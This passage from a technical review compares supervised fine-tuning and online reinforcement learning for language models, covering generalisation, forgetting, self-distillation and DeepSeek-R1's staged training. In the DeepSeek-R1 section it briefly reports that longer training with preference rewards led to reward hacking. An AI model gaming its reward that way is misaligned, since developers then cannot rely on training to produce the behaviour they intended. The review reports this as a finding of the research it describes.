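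Lin and colleagues then changed the demonstrations in two ways. They varied the prompts, using random words for the moves in Sokoban and several values for the face cards. They also replaced the bare answers with step-by-step reasoning. The table gives the Qwen model's success rates in per cent.

| Training | Cards, training rule | Face cards worth 5 | Face cards worth 11, 12, 13 | Sokoban, moves renamed with random symbols |
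|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 61 | 23 | 6 | 0 |
| SFT on answers, varied prompts | 78 | 71 | 7 | 84 |
| SFT on reasoning | 95 | 90 | 86 | 22 |
| SFT on reasoning, varied prompts | 96 | 93 | 89 | 100 |
| RL after brief SFT | 93 | 80 | 80 | 55 |

Training on varied prompts taught the model to read its instructions, but barely improved its performance on the rule that Chu and colleagues used. That rule also introduces numbers above 10, which never appeared in training, so their test combined a new instruction with unfamiliar arithmetic. Training on demonstrations that included reasoning enabled the model to handle the arithmetic. With both varied prompts and these demonstrations, SFT did better than RL in every column.

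This comparison somewhat favours SFT. Lin and colleagues picked each method's best checkpoint by its average on the test conditions. Some of their RL runs were also weak, such as Llama's, which solved only 43 per cent of ordinary Sokoban puzzles. The reasoning demonstrations came from a Qwen3 model that the team had first trained with RL on the same tasks.

A fixed prompt can't be the whole explanation, because RL in the original experiment also trained on only one rule. The difference is probably that reward also reinforces using the rule, if the model still does so. SFT on a bare formula raises the probability of its tokens whether or not the model uses the rule to produce them. This would also explain why RL could not restore generalisation in the model with too much SFT. A model that has stopped using the rule still gets full reward in training, where the rule never changes, so RL has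 nothing to correct.

### Training length, data quality and model strength

Ren and colleagues studied when SFT on mathematics improves performance in other subjects. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,000 long mathematics solutions written by Qwen3-32B. After one pass through the data, the model showed large gains in mathematics and small gains or losses elsewhere, much as in the experiment by Huan and colleagues.

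When SFT continued for eight passes over the data, many scores outside mathematics fell at first, then recovered and rose above the base model's. Responses became much longer early in training and shortened again as the scores recovered. When responses were longest, the model often kept exploring approaches that led nowhere. A researcher who stopped training at that point would have concluded that SFT doesn't generalise.

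To separate the effect of repetition from that of the number of updates, the team compared three schedules of 640 updates each. The third used batches eight times as large as the other two.

| Test | Base model | 20,000 examples, one pass | 2,500 examples, eight passes | 20,000 examples, eight passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.7 | 48.0 | 61.7 | 66.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 37.5 | 45.4 | 51.7 | 55.1 |
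| GPQA Diamond | 44.1 | 46.8 | 59.9 | 63.3 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 64.2 | 59.8 | 63.4 | 68.9 |

Training repeatedly on a small set of examples helped more than training once on a set eight times as large. But when the team doubled the step size, never reduced it and trained for 16 passes, scores fell broadly, even in mathematics.

Training on poor solutions did lasting damage. With human-written solutions from NuminaMath, which often skip steps, the model's LiveCodeBench score fell from 37.5 to 20.4 and its IFEval score from 64.2 to 52.8. With clean, short solutions to the same problems, the scores rose to 40.3 and 71.7. The results also depended on model strength. After training on identical data with long reasoning, a 14-billion-parameter model improved across subjects, while a 1.7-billion-parameter model gained little or got worse on every test.

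Two experiments of this kind got opposite results on HaluEval, despite starting from the same base model. Huan and colleagues reported that the score fell from 35.7 to 2.3 after SFT, while Ren and colleagues reported a rise from 54.7 to 72.8. The base model's scores differ by 19 points, so the teams must have run or graded the test differently. Longer training may also explain part of the contrast, but we can't say how much.

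Most of this work concerns SFT alone. In one direct comparison, Ren and colleagues gave SFT and GRPO the same base model, problems, batch size and number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests, and results on general abilities were mixed. They do not conclude that SFT is better in general, because total compute differed and GRPO is sensitive to its settings, but the result does show that the ranking of the two methods can reverse.

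### Giving SFT as many responses as RL

A subtler imbalance is in the amount of data. Even when both methods use the same problems, SFT typically trains on one response to each, while GRPO trains on a group. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed this imbalance in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems from the DAPO project. Their RL run used GRPO with eight rollouts per problem. For SFT, they used responses from Qwen3-14B and from the model their RL run had produced. They tested every model on 12 sets of questions outside mathematics, including science, planning and common sense.

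| Training | Responses | Average on the 12 tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 33.8 |
| RL | About 138,000 | 43.8 |
| SFT, one correct response per problem, from Qwen3-14B | 15,607 | 34.9 |
| SFT, one correct response per problem, from the RL-trained model | 14,512 | 38.7 |
| SFT, as many responses as RL, from Qwen3-14B | About 138,000 | 36.7 |
| SFT, as many responses as RL, from the RL-trained model | About 138,000 | 43.7 |
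| SFT, as many responses as RL, 90% from the RL-trained model and 10% from Qwen3-14B | About 138,000 | 44.4 |

SFT matched RL only in mathematics when it used one response per problem. With as many responses as RL, it matched RL elsewhere too, and with the mixture it scored 0.6 points higher. That lead is about one standard error of the difference and comes from a single training run for each method, so it is best treated as a tie. On Qwen3-8B-Base, SFT with the best mixture, which was half and half, scored 42.6, compared with 42.5 for RL.

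About 98,600 of the 138,000 responses had wrong final answers, and SFT trained the model to imitate these too. They seem to have done no harm, since replacing about 10,000 of them with correct responses changed the average only from 43.7 to 43.4. Two grading models rated the intermediate steps wholly or mostly correct in 82 to 91 per cent of a sample.

The improvement came from the variety of responses. When Hou and colleagues trained for three passes on the 39,600 correct responses, nearly as many training examples in total, the model did worse than after one pass through all 138,000. This seems to contradict the finding that repetition beats variety, but the training data may explain the difference. The experiment that favoured repetition used long solutions from Qwen3-32B, which were hard for a base model to absorb and needed several passes, whereas most of the responses here came from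 a close relative of the model being trained.

Hou and colleagues suggest that a larger set helps because it contains rarer solution methods. They had a model label the methods in each response and found 138, including modular arithmetic and proof by contradiction. One response per problem covered 101 of them adequately, and eight covered 132. A model trained without the responses that used rare methods used those methods less often on new questions, and succeeded with them less often. This shows that models learn rare methods from the data, but the experiment doesn't measure how much of the ten-point gain in the average comes from them.

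Answer format may again explain part of the gap. MMLU-Pro, one of the 12 tests, is multiple choice with up to ten options, so guessing would score about 10 per cent. After SFT on one response per problem from Qwen3-14B, the model scored 1.1 per cent on MMLU-Pro and 0.8 per cent on a related test. Without these two tests, the averages are 37.5 for the base model, 41.7 and 43.2 for the two one-response SFT models, and 44.7 for RL. RL's lead over the two SFT models shrinks from 8.9 and 5.1 points to 3.0 and 1.5.

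### Copying a model that RL has already trained

The best SFT data in this experiment came mostly from the RL run used as the comparison. To reach 43.7 with SFT, Hou and colleagues first had to train a model with RL and then train a second model on its outputs. The second model matched the first in mathematics, which shows that SFT taught it well, but it was learning behaviour that RL had already found.

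Still, the result shows that lessons can carry over to other subjects without RL's scoring or its penalties for wrong answers. SFT on mathematical text alone produced a model that did as well as its teacher on science and planning, so whatever carried over was present in that text.

This doesn't show that SFT could have replaced RL, because the more useful responses came from a version of the student that RL had already improved. Training on 138,000 of that model's responses raised the average by 9.9 points, compared with 2.9 for the same number from Qwen3-14B. Qwen3-14B is better at maths and learned much of its reasoning from larger models trained with RL, so neither ability nor a history of RL is enough to make a model an equally good source.

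This evidence lacks a useful comparison with SFT on an equally large set of the base model's own correct answers, with no RL at any point. Related experiments give some reason to doubt that such SFT would do as well. In *DeepSeekMath*, a model trained on its own early answers fell behind one that kept sampling new answers to train on. In the experiment with invented string functions, SFT on a model's own correct answers did not teach it to build longer chains.

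### What theory predicts

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simple form of planning in which a model finds a route through a network of points. Each point could be an arrangement of toy blocks, for instance, connected to every arrangement that one legal move can produce. The model is given a start and a target and writes the points along a route between them.

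They assume that the model chooses each next point from the target and its current position alone. SFT then reproduces the frequencies in the demonstrations, as it does with whole responses:

P(next | target, current) = N(target, current, next) / N(target, current)

N counts how often each combination occurs in the demonstrations. If no demonstrated route to a target T passes through a point E, every choice at E fits the data equally well, so the model learns nothing about how to get from E to T.

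Online RL trains the model on its own attempts to get from A to T. Some of these rollouts pass through E and reach T. Rewarding them teaches the model which way to go from E, so it can later answer how to get from E to T, even though it never trained on that question.

When rewards are 0 or 1 and there is no KL penalty, each policy-gradient step amounts to SFT on the model's own correct rollouts. Wang and colleagues therefore attribute RL's advantage here to the new routes the model finds. In experiments with a one-layer network, more SFT on the original routes steadily lowered accuracy on new pairs of points, while RL raised it.

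RL limits this advantage by making the model's outputs less varied. They prove that without a KL penalty, variety keeps falling even after every training answer is correct. In their experiment, the model ended with one route for each pair, and its accuracy on new pairs declined. A KL penalty preserved variety but limited how much the model could improve.

Hou and colleagues' theory is more favourable to RL. In it, each problem has K correct methods, but a test question can be solved by only one of them. SFT learns to use a method reliably if at least 1/log K of the demonstrations use it, but succeeds at most half the time if 1/K or fewer do. RL succeeds with every method, because the model starts with all of them equally likely and the calculation rewards every correct method at once instead of sampling a few. A real model starts out more likely to use some methods than others, as the toy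 model did with B and C, and RL tends to make those methods even more likely.

Both analyses use tiny networks, and the assumption behind the route-finding result leaves little room for SFT to generalise. A large language model shares parameters across situations, so a demonstration can teach it about situations the demonstration doesn't cover. The Qwen model that learned from a number game, for example, also improved at competition mathematics.

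### Objective, data or set-up?

The objectives alone produce a narrower difference in generalisation than the slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" suggests. SFT trains the model to reproduce the demonstrator's text, including anything in it that works only in the training conditions. Online RL strengthens what the model already does when it succeeds, so habits such as reading the instructions tend to survive. But this protects only habits the model still has. If they are missing, RL on one fixed rule doesn't reward the model for acquiring them.

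Most of the measured gap in generalisation between SFT and online RL comes from differences in the training data. Varied prompts, written reasoning, careful solutions and many different responses each helped SFT generalise better. Online RL produces much of this material automatically, in text close to what the model would already write. Whether to credit RL or its data is partly a question of definition, but a developer who can get such text elsewhere may not need online RL.

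The experimental set-up also accounts for part of the difference in generalisation, though nobody has measured how much. Early stopping, unreadable answers, a test that combined a new rule with new numbers, and retries with feedback all affected the reported scores.

If a developer's training data has short answers in a single prompt format, RL is still likely to generalise much better than SFT. Varying the prompts is an easy first remedy. With varied prompts, SFT on answers from an ordinary search program beat RL at Sokoban with renamed moves. For unfamiliar arithmetic and general reasoning, the demonstrations that let SFT match RL came from models trained with RL, or from models trained to imitate them.

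## Does online RL forget less?

Training on a new task can also damage abilities a model already had, which researchers call forgetting, or catastrophic forgetting when the loss is severe. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026) used SFT to teach Qwen3-8B to estimate the nutrients in a described meal. One model trained this way responded to "Hello, world!" with an amount of carbohydrate. Qwen3-8B recognised 99.6 per cent of queries unrelated to food before the training, but only 10.7 per cent afterwards.

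Tang and colleagues compared 19 fine-tuned models with the models they came from. Sixteen were popular mathematics and programming models that other developers had published. SFT lowered scores for general abilities by 33.2 points on average. Forgetting is therefore common after SFT in practice, but the comparison included no RL, so it can't show whether RL would have caused less forgetting.

### Models with equal gains

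A model may forget less only because it learned less, so a fair comparison needs models that have learned the new task equally well. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained dozens of models with each method, varying the learning rate (the size of each update) and other settings. They compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning the new task and keeping older abilities.

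The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. They also trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. RL used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. They measured forgetting in the language models on six benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, instruction-following and programming, and in the robot model on opening and closing drawers.

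RL and SFT both improved performance on the new tasks to similar levels, but RL left the older scores almost unchanged, while SFT lost older abilities. In chemistry and tool use, these losses became severe only as SFT approached its highest accuracy. In mathematics, even small gains came with large losses. The mathematics demonstrations came from DeepSeek-R1, whose long reasoning probably differed a great deal from what the small model would have written, so the choice of teacher may partly explain why the losses were unusually steep.

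The team looked for a measurement that would predict forgetting under either method. This required hundreds of runs, so the team used a small network that labels images. The network first learned to label handwritten digits and items of clothing, then trained further on the digits alone. In this second stage, any even digit counted as a correct label for an even number, and any odd digit for an odd one. The team measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing.

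The KL divergence from the starting network to the trained one, measured on the new task, predicted forgetting best. A curve based on it accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting, whichever method had produced the network, compared with 34 to 58 per cent for measures of how much the weights had changed. For the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71 per cent.

Shenfeld and colleagues then tested whether SFT would forget less if its labels kept the network close to its starting point. For each image, they calculated the distribution over correct labels that was closest to the network's original one, and drew the SFT labels from it. This version of SFT forgot less than RL. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network matched RL's trade-off.

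A further experiment on the chemistry questions tested whether RL's advantage comes from training on the model's own responses or from learning from wrong answers. It compared ordinary GRPO and a version that learned only from correct responses with SFT and SimPO, a relative of DPO that also learns from stored wrong answers. For the same accuracy, both versions of GRPO moved the model less than SFT and SimPO did. Learning from wrong answers therefore doesn't explain RL's advantage in this experiment, but training on the model's own responses might.

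### How far each method moves the toy model

The toy model shows why the source of the responses matters. It starts with probabilities of 0.6 for the wrong answer A, and 0.3 and 0.1 for the correct answers B and C. Many distributions over B and C would be correct every time, but some are closer to the starting point than others. For any such distribution q,

KL(q ‖ start) = KL(q ‖ (0, 0.75, 0.25)) − log 0.4

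The first term is zero when q keeps B three times as likely as C, as it was at the start. The second is fixed, because the model begins with a 0.4 chance of being correct. The closest distribution is therefore (0, 0.75, 0.25), at a distance of 0.92 nats. A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits.

| Where training ends | A | B | C | KL(end ‖ start), in nats |
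|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest distribution that is always correct | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| Copying B and C equally often | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.06 |
| RL without a penalty, if it continues indefinitely | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.20 |
| Copying C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.30 |

*RL's Razor* measures KL divergence in the other direction, from the starting model to the trained one. That divergence would be infinite in every row, because A's probability ends at zero. If each response keeps a probability of at least 0.01, the divergence is 2.09 nats for the closest distribution, 2.33 for B and 3.25 for C, so the order is the same.

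Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the policy gradient leads to the closest distribution. In the simplest case, training discards the model's wrong responses, fits the model exactly to the rest, and repeats. One round would take the toy model to (0, 0.75, 0.25), where every response is correct and further rounds change nothing.

Ordinary RL instead takes small steps. B gains more than C at each step, so the model drifts towards B alone. SFT on a stored set of three quarters B and one quarter C would keep the model at those proportions. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks don't generally meet the conditions of their proof.

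RL still ends much closer to the starting model than SFT on C does, but how far SFT moves the model depends on the demonstrations. SFT on only B would end in the same place as RL, and SFT on an equal mix of B and C would end slightly closer to the start.

The example has only one prompt and no older task, so it can't show forgetting. A real model uses the same parameters for many tasks, and Shenfeld and colleagues don't know why a larger change on the new task should do more damage to the others. The example also treats B and C as equally good. If a developer wants C because it is safer or clearer, a method that keeps the model near B hasn't taught it what the developer wanted.

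### Fresh responses and old ones

Chen, Razin and colleagues (*Retaining by Doing*, 2025) found a similar gap in models of up to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on instruction-following, general knowledge (the MMLU benchmark) or the number game Countdown, then tested it on the other two tasks, as well as on competition mathematics and safety. The SFT demonstrations came from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The table gives changes in percentage points for the larger models.

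| Model and new task | SFT, new task | SFT, other tasks | GRPO, new task | GRPO, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | +25.2 | −27.8 | +18.4 | −3.4 |
| Llama 8B, knowledge | +11.1 | −38.5 | +14.6 | +0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | +25.5 | −36.4 | +60.4 | +0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | +24.2 | −5.6 | +17.0 | −0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, knowledge | +9.4 | −14.6 | +8.4 | −0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | +10.4 | −29.2 | +29.2 | +0.3 |

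Removing GRPO's KL penalty changed little, except for Llama models trained on instructions. Models trained with a basic policy gradient, without GRPO's group comparison, learned less but also forgot little in most cases. Chen and colleagues concluded that models retain older abilities under RL mainly because RL trains on the current model's responses.

SFT on correct responses that the model had written before training still caused severe forgetting. When the model wrote a new set at the start of each pass through the data, SFT scored as well as it did with ordinary demonstrations, with little or no forgetting. The model therefore didn't have to write new responses for every update, so this approach takes much less compute than full online RL.

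The failure with old responses is puzzling because, in the toy example, the starting model's correct responses are three quarters B and one quarter C, which is exactly the always-correct distribution closest to that model. Yet the models trained on old responses ended up far from where they started. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained on instructions, the estimated KL divergence was 52 after SFT on its own old responses, 61 after SFT on the larger model's responses and 2.6 after GRPO. One likely reason is that each prompt had at most five stored responses, and large updates fitted the model to those particular texts instead of the distribution they came from. If so, the size of the updates mattered as well as the source of the data.

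Chen and colleagues also found that KL divergence predicts forgetting less well than *RL's Razor* suggests, with a correlation of 0.52 across their models and tasks. This figure may understate the relationship within each task because it pools tasks with very different scales. Divergences reached over 1,000 on Countdown but stayed below 50 on MMLU. But even within a task, lower divergence did not always mean less forgetting. On MMLU, training a small Qwen model on its own old responses produced less divergence than training it on the larger model's responses (3.0 versus 9.2), but its other abilities fell more (14.0 points versus 11.9).

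Chen and colleagues used simulations with bell curves to explain why RL can forget less than SFT even though reverse KL is mode-seeking, which might be expected to make RL abandon old behaviour for new. RL forgot slightly more than SFT when the model was a single curve that had to move to a new place. But when the model had one curve for old knowledge and another for the new task, RL moved the second and left the first largely intact, while SFT also drew probability away from the old curve. Even with two curves, RL began to forget when the new target was far from anything the model already did. They argue that language models resemble the two-curve case because they already contain many kinds of behaviour.

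### Copying a choice of words

*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes one way that copying demonstrations can make a model wrong about something else, even when every demonstration is correct. The paper uses a simple classifier that scores each word in a small vocabulary and outputs the highest-scoring one. Several words express each answer. All tasks follow the same rule about which answer is right, but the tasks' teachers prefer different words.

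Suppose a model gives two words for yes a score of 1 on an old prompt and gives "no" and "nope" a score of 0, so it correctly answers yes. On a new task, the teacher uses both words for yes equally often but always writes "nope" instead of "no". Copying this teacher might raise the score of "nope" by 1.2 on similar prompts and lower that of "no" by the same amount. The average score of the two negative words is still 0, but "nope" now outscores both words for yes, so the model gets the old prompt wrong.

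RL rewards "no" and "nope" equally, so if the model starts with no preference between them, the exact policy gradient never creates one. Liang and colleagues prove that under these conditions RL keeps perfect accuracy on the old task, while SFT temporarily causes some errors. In simulations of eight successive tasks with almost noise-free updates, SFT caused forgetting at every learning rate they tried, while RL caused none. With only 25 training prompts per task, both methods caused forgetting, but RL caused less.

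The proof depends on several conditions. In the simulations with almost noise-free updates, the gap disappeared when teachers used all words equally, or when the prompts for each task averaged zero. In theory, the errors from SFT also fade if training continues long enough with small enough steps.

RL's perfect record also depends on the model starting with no preference between wordings. Language models already prefer some wordings, and as the drift towards B shows, RL can strengthen such preferences. The study therefore establishes that copying style alone can cause forgetting, but not how much of the forgetting in language models it causes.

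### Letting the model teach itself

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train a model on its own responses when a developer has demonstrations but no scorer. The model acts as its own teacher. The student writes a response from the prompt alone, while the teacher is given the prompt, a demonstration and an instruction to answer in its own way. The teacher's weights are a slowly updated average of the student's. The student learns from the teacher's token probabilities, as in other on-policy distillation, but the method needs no stronger model.

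The method relies on a model's ability to learn from an example in its prompt. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42 per cent of a set of tool-use tasks without demonstrations and 100 per cent when given the matching demonstration. The teacher was 0.68 nats from the original model, while a model trained with SFT was 1.26 nats away. In the toy example, a model given C as a demonstration might still write B half the time. Learning from that teacher would move the student 1.06 nats from its starting point, while copying C directly would move it 2.30 nats.

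Shenfeld and colleagues trained one model on chemistry, tool use and medicine in turn. With SFT, the model began losing each skill when it moved on to the next, while with self-distillation it largely kept all three. Self-distillation also taught new facts better. After training on questions about natural disasters in 2025, the self-distilled model gave fully correct answers to 89 per cent of questions, compared with 80 per cent for the SFT model. On questions that used the facts indirectly, the self-distilled model scored 98 per cent and the SFT model 80 per cent.

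Self-distillation can also preserve a model's reasoning when demonstrations contain only answers. Olmo-3-7B-Think scored 31.2 per cent on medical questions before training. SFT on answers without reasoning shortened its responses and lowered its score to 23.5 per cent, while self-distillation raised its score to 43.7 per cent.

*Learning without Overwriting* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation for the better retention. It studies a student model that learns routes through a network of junctions. A hint changes the teacher's choice only at the junction where the student went wrong. In the paper's simulations, the student's choices at other junctions changed little, but forgetting could get worse when the new and old tasks conflicted.

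Self-distillation also has limits. The 3-billion-parameter model learned too little from demonstrations in the prompt, and SFT did better on the new task. The method also worked poorly for turning a model that answers directly into one that reasons at length. Training took about four times as long as SFT. Student models sometimes began their answers with "Based on the text" when they had been given no text.

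Another weakness of the comparison with SFT was that Shenfeld and colleagues chose the settings for each method only by its score on the new task. This can select SFT settings that cause a great deal of forgetting for a very small gain in that score.

### Smaller updates

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, repeated the tool-use experiment with different settings. The original model averaged 65.0 per cent on the six benchmarks of older abilities. After SFT with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 64 demonstrations per update, it scored 67.4 per cent on tool use, but its average on those six benchmarks fell to 54.3 per cent.

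They then lowered the learning rate to 10⁻⁵ and used 16 demonstrations per update. The model scored 66.3 per cent on tool use, 1.03 points lower than with the earlier settings, and 63.5 per cent on the older benchmarks, 9.27 points higher. The demonstrations and the number of passes through them stayed the same, but the smaller batches gave the model four times as many updates, so it could still learn the task in small steps.

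Joshi and colleagues next tried 21 combinations of learning rate and batch size for SFT, and 42 combinations of settings for self-distillation. For each method, they added the gain on the new task to the change in older abilities, now measured on nine kinds of test, and chose the settings with the highest total.

| New task | SFT, new task | SFT, older abilities | Self-distillation, new task | Self-distillation, older abilities |
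|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | +34.6 | −1.4 | +37.0 | −3.2 |
| Tool use | +28.5 | −2.8 | +28.5 | −2.1 |
| US bar exam | +23.3 | −9.9 | +26.7 | −5.4 |

SFT and self-distillation performed about equally well on chemistry and tool use, but self-distillation was clearly better on the bar exam. With the loss in older abilities limited to 3 points, self-distillation could gain 18.5 points on the exam and SFT only 7.3.

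Self-distillation also worked well over a wider range of learning rates than SFT, but it still needed tuning. Both methods caused catastrophic forgetting at high learning rates. In the chemistry experiment, choosing settings only by performance on the new task increased forgetting for both methods. For SFT, that choice raised the chemistry score by 2.2 points but lowered performance elsewhere by 7.1 points.

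Most of the loss was on tests that required a written response, such as programs, solutions or refusals. At the highest learning rate, scores on these tests fell by 20 to 49 points, while scores on multiple-choice tests fell by 3 to 8. Some of the apparent forgetting may therefore be a failure to produce a usable response rather than a loss of knowledge.

Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate for SFT. It reduced forgetting, but the model did not reach the same score on the new task, even after ten passes through the data. Their batch sizes of 64 or 128 may explain the difference, since larger batches mean fewer updates, and a model learns little from a few small updates.

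### Has anyone tuned RL as carefully?

Joshi and colleagues also reran four of Chen and colleagues' comparisons with GRPO. The table gives each method's gain on the new task, followed by the change in other abilities.

| Llama model and new task | SFT, original settings | SFT, smaller updates | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, knowledge | +9.3, −33.0 | +12.1, +0.6 | +12.0, −1.2 |
| 8B, instructions | +22.6, −25.9 | +18.2, −1.6 | +21.4, −2.0 |
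| 1B, knowledge | +4.3, −24.0 | +6.2, −2.7 | +8.7, −0.1 |
| 1B, instructions | +26.3, −20.8 | +24.6, −3.9 | +21.6, −0.3 |

Smaller updates removed most of the forgetting in every row. With these smaller updates, SFT preserved older abilities about as well as GRPO at 8 billion parameters, although GRPO improved more at following instructions. At 1 billion parameters, GRPO still preserved older abilities better than SFT.

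These results refute the claim that SFT must cause catastrophic forgetting because someone else wrote the responses, and the stronger claim that a model must train on its own responses to learn without severe forgetting. They don't show that SFT and RL balance learning and retention equally well. Joshi and colleagues ran GRPO with one set of settings in each row, but searched widely over settings for SFT and self-distillation in their main experiments. Better settings might have improved GRPO's gains, its retention or both. Joshi and colleagues list RL with automatic checking among the open questions.

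The new results also don't refute *RL's Razor*, which compared the best trade-offs from many settings for both methods. It tried SFT with the same low learning rate and small batch that worked for tool use in the new experiments, but on a smaller model. It also reported substantial forgetting after SFT on chemistry with models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, while Joshi and colleagues found a loss of only 1.4 points at 7 billion. They also had trouble reproducing the amount of forgetting that the self-distillation paper reported for SFT, and don't know why. Differences in the demonstrations or in how each team ran the older tests could be responsible.

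### Changing the weight of each token

A developer can also reduce forgetting by changing how much each demonstrated token counts. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *InfoSFT*, multiply a token's usual SFT gradient by

w(q) = q × [log(0.93 / 0.07) − log(q / (1 − q))], or zero if this is negative

Here q is the model's current probability for the token, and 0.93 is roughly the average probability the model gives to tokens in its own correct responses. A token with a probability of 0.01 gets a weight of 0.07, one at 0.5 gets 1.29, and one above 0.93 gets zero. The model therefore learns mostly from tokens with intermediate probabilities, and the least likely tokens no longer dominate the update.

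On the chemistry questions, this method gave a better trade-off between new and older abilities than ordinary SFT across several learning rates and training lengths. Both used the same demonstrations, none of which the model had written. The drawback is that the model learns little from very unlikely tokens, even when they contain something it needs to learn.

### Method, data and settings

The training settings account for the largest losses. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on general knowledge, a lower learning rate and smaller batches turned a 33-point loss into a slight gain, with the same method and demonstrations. If researchers choose SFT's settings only by performance on the new task and then find catastrophic forgetting, the result mostly reflects their choice of settings.

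The training data also affect forgetting. Training on fresh responses from the model reduced forgetting at settings where training on old ones did not, and SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model came close to RL's trade-off between learning the new task and keeping old abilities. In the small image network, SFT on the labels closest to the starting model's predictions beat RL. RL that learned only from successes retained about as much as ordinary GRPO, so scoring has no clear protective effect beyond selecting the responses the model learns from.

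Online RL is still a safer default for a developer who can't test many settings, because it has usually preserved more of a model's earlier abilities without special tuning. Its advantage over well-tuned SFT is smaller than the early comparisons suggested, and nobody has measured it in large models. Measuring it would require searching over settings for both methods and using the same rule to weigh gains on the new task against losses on old ones.

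## How are the two combined?

Developers usually run SFT first and online RL second. SFT teaches the model a usable format and raises its pass rate enough for scores to be informative. RL then trains the model on its own attempts. InstructGPT followed this order in 2022. Newer recipes repeat the two steps, and several methods now fall between SFT and RL.

### The stages of DeepSeek-R1

R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with RL alone, reasoned well but wrote text that was hard to read, and it handled ordinary requests poorly. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to the same base model and alternated SFT and RL in four stages, which *DeepSeek-R1* describes:

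1. SFT on a few thousand examples of reasoning in a readable, conversational style.
2. RL on reasoning tasks, with programs checking the answers. An extra reward equal to the share of words in the intended language discouraged the model from mixing languages.
3. SFT on about 800,000 examples. DeepSeek sampled many responses from the stage 2 model, kept the best and added data on writing and other tasks that need little reasoning.
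4. RL on a mixture of tasks, with programs scoring the reasoning and reward models scoring helpfulness and harmlessness.

The table gives percentage scores after each stage. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions, and AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of a reference model.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
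|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero (RL only) | 77.9 | 75.8 | 50.0 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| After stage 1 (SFT) | 59.0 | 66.1 | 57.5 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| After stage 2 (RL) | 74.0 | 70.7 | 63.5 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| After stage 3 (SFT) | 78.1 | 71.2 | 64.6 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| After stage 4 (RL), the finished R1 | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

Fine-tuning on a few thousand demonstrations made the model far better than R1-Zero at following instructions, but left it 19 points behind on the AIME. DeepSeek attributes this gap to the small size of the dataset. The first round of RL recovered most of the lost reasoning performance and barely changed the score on IFEval, a test of instruction following. The large SFT stage helped most on tasks that the first round of RL had not covered. It raised the score on Aider-Polyglot, a test of code editing, from 25.6 to 44.8.

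The last stage mainly trained the model to give responses people would probably prefer. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) argues that DeepSeek could use reward models safely at this point because the earlier stages had already made the reasoning robust. DeepSeek still limited the preference rewards to the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training with them led to reward hacking.

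R1 barely beat R1-Zero on the AIME, and it did worse on GPQA Diamond and on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (78.8 against 88.1). The extra stages improved readability and general usefulness more than reasoning. DeepSeek suspects that SFT can hinder reasoning, because solutions written by people often leave out the reflection and checking that help a model. These scores can't confirm that, since the language reward also slightly reduced accuracy and DeepSeek did not report results for a version of R1 with one stage removed.

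### RL's share of the computing

R1's RL was small next to its pretraining. Lambert compared the two for three models in December 2026:

| Model | Pretraining, GPU-hours | RL, GPU-hours | RL relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | About 5% |
| Beam (October 2026) | Under 4.1 million | About 7.1 million | More than 1.7 times |
| Inkling 2 Small (November 2026) | About 0.11 million | About 0.44 million | About 4 times |

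The last row is partly a guess, because Thinking Machines Lab published how long pretraining Inkling 2 Small took but not how many GPUs it used. Lambert also shows an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that, between early 2024 and late 2026, pretraining fell from 67 to 7 per cent of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined computing, while post-training rose from 5 to 55 per cent.

The same number of GPU-hours can involve different numbers of operations, because RL spends much of its time sampling, which leaves a GPU's arithmetic units partly idle. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* puts the pretraining of R1's base model at about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, or roughly 310 trillion per GPU per second. The 32-billion-parameter model in Hugging Face's example generates 1,200 tokens a second on one GPU. At two operations per parameter per token, that is about 77 trillion operations a second,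 a quarter of the pretraining rate. If the same ratio held for Beam and its RL were all sampling, Beam's figure of 1.7 would shrink to about 0.4. The comparison mixes different models and GPUs, so it shows only that the two measures can differ several-fold.

### How much SFT should come first?

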